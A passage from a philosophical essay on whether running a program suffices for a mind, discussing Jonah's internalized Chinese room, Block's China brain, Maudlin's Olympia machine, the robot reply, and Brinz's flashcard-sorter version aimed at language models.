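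But speakers follow that rule whenever they talk, while Jonah could not use his supposed Chinese even to escape a fire. Restrepo describes the man as computationally equivalent to someone who really understands the language. The program may be equivalent to such a person's knowledge of Chinese, but Jonah as a whole is not equivalent to a bilingual speaker of Chinese and English. Such a speaker could explain in English what the last Chinese message was about, which Jonah could not do.

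Jonah would be equivalent only if someone connected the program to the rest of what he knows. Rapaport thinks that if the two halves of the Kornese program shared information, such as what they saw, the system would probably work out that it knew both languages. Jonah might learn Chinese in the same way, but he would then be doing more than running P.

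## Would another material, a robot body or another kind of program change the result?

A second mind in Jonah is hard to rule out because he already has a mind, which might not notice another. In the sixth chapter of his book, Bringsjord considers things that nobody would credit with a mind. His arbitrary realization argument is that functionalism must be false because it implies that absurd physical realizations of a program would have minds. The book's table of contents lists two versions of the argument, followed by a discussion of Olympia, an imaginary machine that Tim Maudlin designed.

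### Odd materials

How absurd these realizations can get depends on what functionalism requires of them. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a paper he first published in 1978, describes a simple version that ties minds to machine tables. A machine table specifies, for every state and input, what the machine puts out and which state it enters next. On this version, anything with a mind realizes some table of the right sort, and each kind of mental state is one of the states in the table. Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

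| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output, go to state 2 | Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime | Coke, stay in state 1 | Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

If a Coke machine had desires, then under this kind of functionalism, wanting a dime would be state 1 and wanting a nickel would be state 2. The table specifies only how the states lead to each other and to the outputs, so they could be positions of a lever or charges in a chip. Block allows that they could even be nonphysical.

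Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, contrasts programs with valve lifters. A valve lifter can be made of many materials, but it must be strong enough to lift a valve, so a photon is too weak to be one. A program requires no such mechanical task. To run it, a system needs enough distinguishable states, the ability to read and change a tape, and a structure that would make it respond correctly to any other tape. Water pipes, windmills and old beer cans could all meet these conditions.

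Arguments from odd materials generally take this form:

1. If functionalism is true, anything that realizes the right program has a mind.
2. Some absurd object could realize the right program.
3. That object would not have a mind.
4. So functionalism is false.

Functionalists who tie minds to programs have to accept the opening premise. They can also hardly deny that some absurd object would meet the conditions for running a program, because those conditions are so undemanding. But they can ask how anyone knows that the object has no mind.

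Block's examples make this question harder, because his systems behave like people. He imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights on the wall show what the senses are registering, buttons control the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the current state. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M if the card reads G and the light for input 17 comes on. Block then gives these jobs to the population of China. A billion people, each with a two-way radio and one simple task, control an artificial body for an hour while satellites display the current state. During that hour, the whole system has the same functional organization as you.

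Jonah does alone what Block divides among a billion people. His case is more useful because we can at least ask him whether he understands anything. No member of the population is supposed to have the new mind, so asking them would not tell us whether that mind understands anything.

Block concludes only that there is a prima facie doubt whether the population has any mental states, especially felt ones such as pain. He calls a theory liberal if it grants minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. A theory that identifies pain with a brain state is chauvinist, because it denies pain to creatures that have minds but no brains. Block argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults. Bringsjord needs more than a prima facie doubt, because he wants to show that functionalism is false.

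Maudlin also rejects the computational view of the mind, but he refuses to argue from odd materials, a tactic he calls "the ploy of funny instantiation". He may share the intuition that beer cans can't be conscious, but he sees no reason to give it any weight. He finds it as incomprehensible that impulses in neurons produce a toothache as that pulses of water in pipes could. He takes the same attitude to a computer that performs one step every thousand years and lies in pieces for the other 999. It would be very odd for such a machine to be conscious, but he can't turn the oddity into an objection.

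Two 1994 reviews of Bringsjord's book have "agnosticism" in their titles: Marina Brown and Joseph O'Rourke's "Agnosticism about the Arbitrary Realization Argument" and Brian Scholl's "Intuitions, Agnosticism, and Conscious Robots". Maudlin's comparison with neurons is a good reason for agnosticism, because someone who knew nothing about brains and saw one for the first time would probably think it no more capable of consciousness than beer cans.

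### Olympia

Maudlin's own argument is about how little a machine has to *do* to run a program. He sets out to build the laziest machine that could be conscious if the computational view were true, and uses it to show that three claims conflict:

- Running some program on some tape is enough for a conscious experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing has such an experience unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
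- What a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period, so adding an object that does nothing makes no difference.

He begins with an ordinary machine, Klara, that runs the toothache program. Her tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Suppose we record which trough she visits at each step and what she does to it, then rearrange the troughs in the order of her visits. If she returns to a trough, we put a second one at the later place and connect the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.

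Olympia starts out as a simple arm that moves along this row once, filling and emptying the troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm never checks what a trough contains, so it would make the same movements whatever the troughs held. It is therefore not running Klara's program, just as a recording of one side of a phone call is not responding to the other speaker.

Maudlin then adds a copy of Klara for every step. A block of wood jams each copy in the state Klara was in at that step, and a chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the trough contains what it did in the original run, the float stays still when the arm passes. Otherwise, the float moves and pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. Olympia now responds correctly to any tape, so she is running the program.

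On the original tape, though, no float moves, the copies of Klara stay still and the chains stay slack, so the physical activity is the same as when there was only an arm. If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one. Without the copies, she is no longer performing a nontrivial computation, so she has none. But the copies did nothing during the run, so they can't have made the difference.

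A much smaller change has the same effect. If the chains rust until they would snap if pulled, Olympia stops running the program, and her toothache should vanish even though the run goes exactly as before.

Defenders of the computational view could give up the claim that experience depends only on what actually happens, and say that what the system *would* have done on another tape may matter too. Maudlin answers with two recordings of a brain in which the same neurons fire in the same pattern. Between the recordings, someone cuts a connection that played no part in either. The cut changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances, so they would have to allow that the person might have been conscious only during the first recording.

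Maudlin concedes that understanding seems to depend on dispositions more than a toothache does, but he thinks it absurd that a thin strip of metal between motionless gears could stop Olympia from meaning what she writes. This is less convincing than his argument about the toothache, because we judge whether a pupil understands an answer partly by what she would have said to a different question. The Olympia argument is therefore weaker when applied to understanding Chinese, the ability at issue in Jonah's case, than when applied to consciousness.

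Olympia still supports Bringsjord against a computational account of consciousness in a way that Jonah can't, because her case does not rely on anyone's report of what he notices. It doesn't help critics to suggest a second mind that nobody has noticed, because that mind, too, would have to come and go with machinery that does nothing. Maudlin rejects Searle's argument because it leaves room for a second mind, but says that Olympia establishes Searle's intended conclusion that having a mind is not merely a matter of running a program.

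Neither she nor the arbitrary realization argument is enough to establish Bringsjord's conclusion that the Person Building Project will fail. Maudlin says his argument does not rule out a conscious brain made of silicon or water pipes that reproduces the causal activity of our neurons as well as their program. An engineer could accept everything Maudlin says and still try to build such a brain.

### A robot body

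Defenders of the robot reply, which Searle attributes to people at Yale, concede that a computer that only exchanges symbols with people might understand nothing. They propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers, pick them up and take them to customers. They think the word for a hamburger would then mean something to it.

Searle answers that this gives up the original claim, because if the program also needs causal connections with the world, it isn't enough by itself. He adds that these connections wouldn't produce understanding either. If he were inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would drive the motors. He would still only be matching shapes by following rules, and would have no idea that he was moving an arm.

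The concession is a serious problem for strong AI but not for the Person Building Project, which already planned to build robots. Defenders of the robot reply reject the Jonah argument's premise that a robot could get its understanding only from its program.

Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, uses a car engine to explain what a body might add. A computer replaces the engine's mechanical control system. It senses the engine's state, simulates the old mechanism, and adjusts the fuel mixture and timing accordingly. The simulation also does the old mechanism's job, if we count the sensors and the parts that adjust the engine as part of it. The fuel mixture changes without the driver or the designer having to interpret the computer's outputs.

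The example refutes the idea that a computer's symbols have no connection with anything until a person interprets them. It does not show that the computer understands what fuel is, and few people would say that it does.

If Jonah controls the robot, he will picture marks from the camera and marks for the motors, and will not know that there is a hamburger in front of him. But the camera and the arms are outside his head, so he no longer contains the whole system. A defender of the robot reply can then say of Jonah what the Berkeley group said of the man in the room, that he is only a part of the thing that understands. Visualizing the camera as well would not help Jonah, because a visualized camera doesn't receive any light. If he used his own eyes instead, he would see a hamburger whenever certain marks appeared on the tape, and might start to learn the Chinese word for it.

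Ten years after his book, Bringsjord returned to robots with Noel. In *Real Robots and the Missing Thought-Experiment in the Chinese Room Dialectic*, Bringsjord and Noel (2002) proposed that the debate still lacked a thought experiment that could defeat the robot reply. It would have to have a person do the work of the sensors and motors as well as the program, without letting him find out what the robot is looking at.

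### Programs that learn

Damper also complains that Searle says almost nothing about how the program in the room works. Schank's programs could not have passed a Turing test, and when Damper wrote, nobody knew how to build one that could. Readers had to imagine the program themselves, and Damper thinks they have argued for decades partly because they imagined different programs.

Some philosophers think that language models escape the argument. Brinz (2025), in *The Flashcard Sorter*, discusses three reasons for this view. A language model represents a word by a long list of numbers, called a vector, instead of a single symbol. It learns from examples how to get from a prompt to a response, whereas Searle's man receives finished rules. Some models also learn from images and sound.

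Brinz replies with a Chinese room that has all three features. In it, you volunteer for a study in which you sort flashcards printed with pictograms. Each day you receive a parcel of boxes, set one box aside, and use a rule book labelled MODEL to fill a new box from the others. You then compare your box with the one you set aside and use a second book, labelled TRAINING, to revise the rules in the first. Later you fill several boxes at a time, and a single extra card each morning determines the revisions. Eventually the training stops, and you only sort cards.

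One day the police arrest you for explaining how to build bombs. The pictograms were ancient Egyptian numbers, and each box of about 12,000 cards was the vector for a word. At first you were learning to predict the next word of a text. The extra cards were grades that people gave your answers.

The police think they can prove that you understood. They point out that your boxes for "trigger" and "detonator" contained similar numbers, and that you changed the box for "trigger" depending on whether the surrounding words were about bombs or emotions. The MODEL book is in your handwriting, and some of the boxes you trained on encoded pictures of bombs. You insist that you had no idea what any of it meant, and Brinz thinks you would be right.

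He concludes only that if the Chinese room argument works against programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules, it also works against language models. He doesn't claim that it works against either, and he says that his version inherits all the problems of the original. For example, the sorter has books and boxes around him, so the systems reply applies to him just as it did to Searle's man.

Jonah's case is the same whether a program uses written rules or learned numbers. A trained language model produces its response by arithmetic on vectors, and a Turing machine can do that arithmetic. If the model picks some of its words at random, someone can write random digits on the tape in advance, and Jonah would picture the marks changing as before. He could also run the training, because the procedure that adjusts the numbers is a program too.

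A critic might say that a model understands "detonator" because of its history, since its numbers come from texts and pictures that people made about real detonators. Block grants that some mental states depend on history in this way. An exact duplicate of you made this morning would not remember your childhood, because it didn't have one. He therefore limits functionalism to states that depend only on what is inside the person.

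If understanding Chinese is not one of those states, two machines could run the same program while only one of them understood Chinese. The critic would then agree with Bringsjord that running a program is not enough for understanding. But a machine with the right history could still understand, and engineers can give a machine a history just as they can give it a camera.
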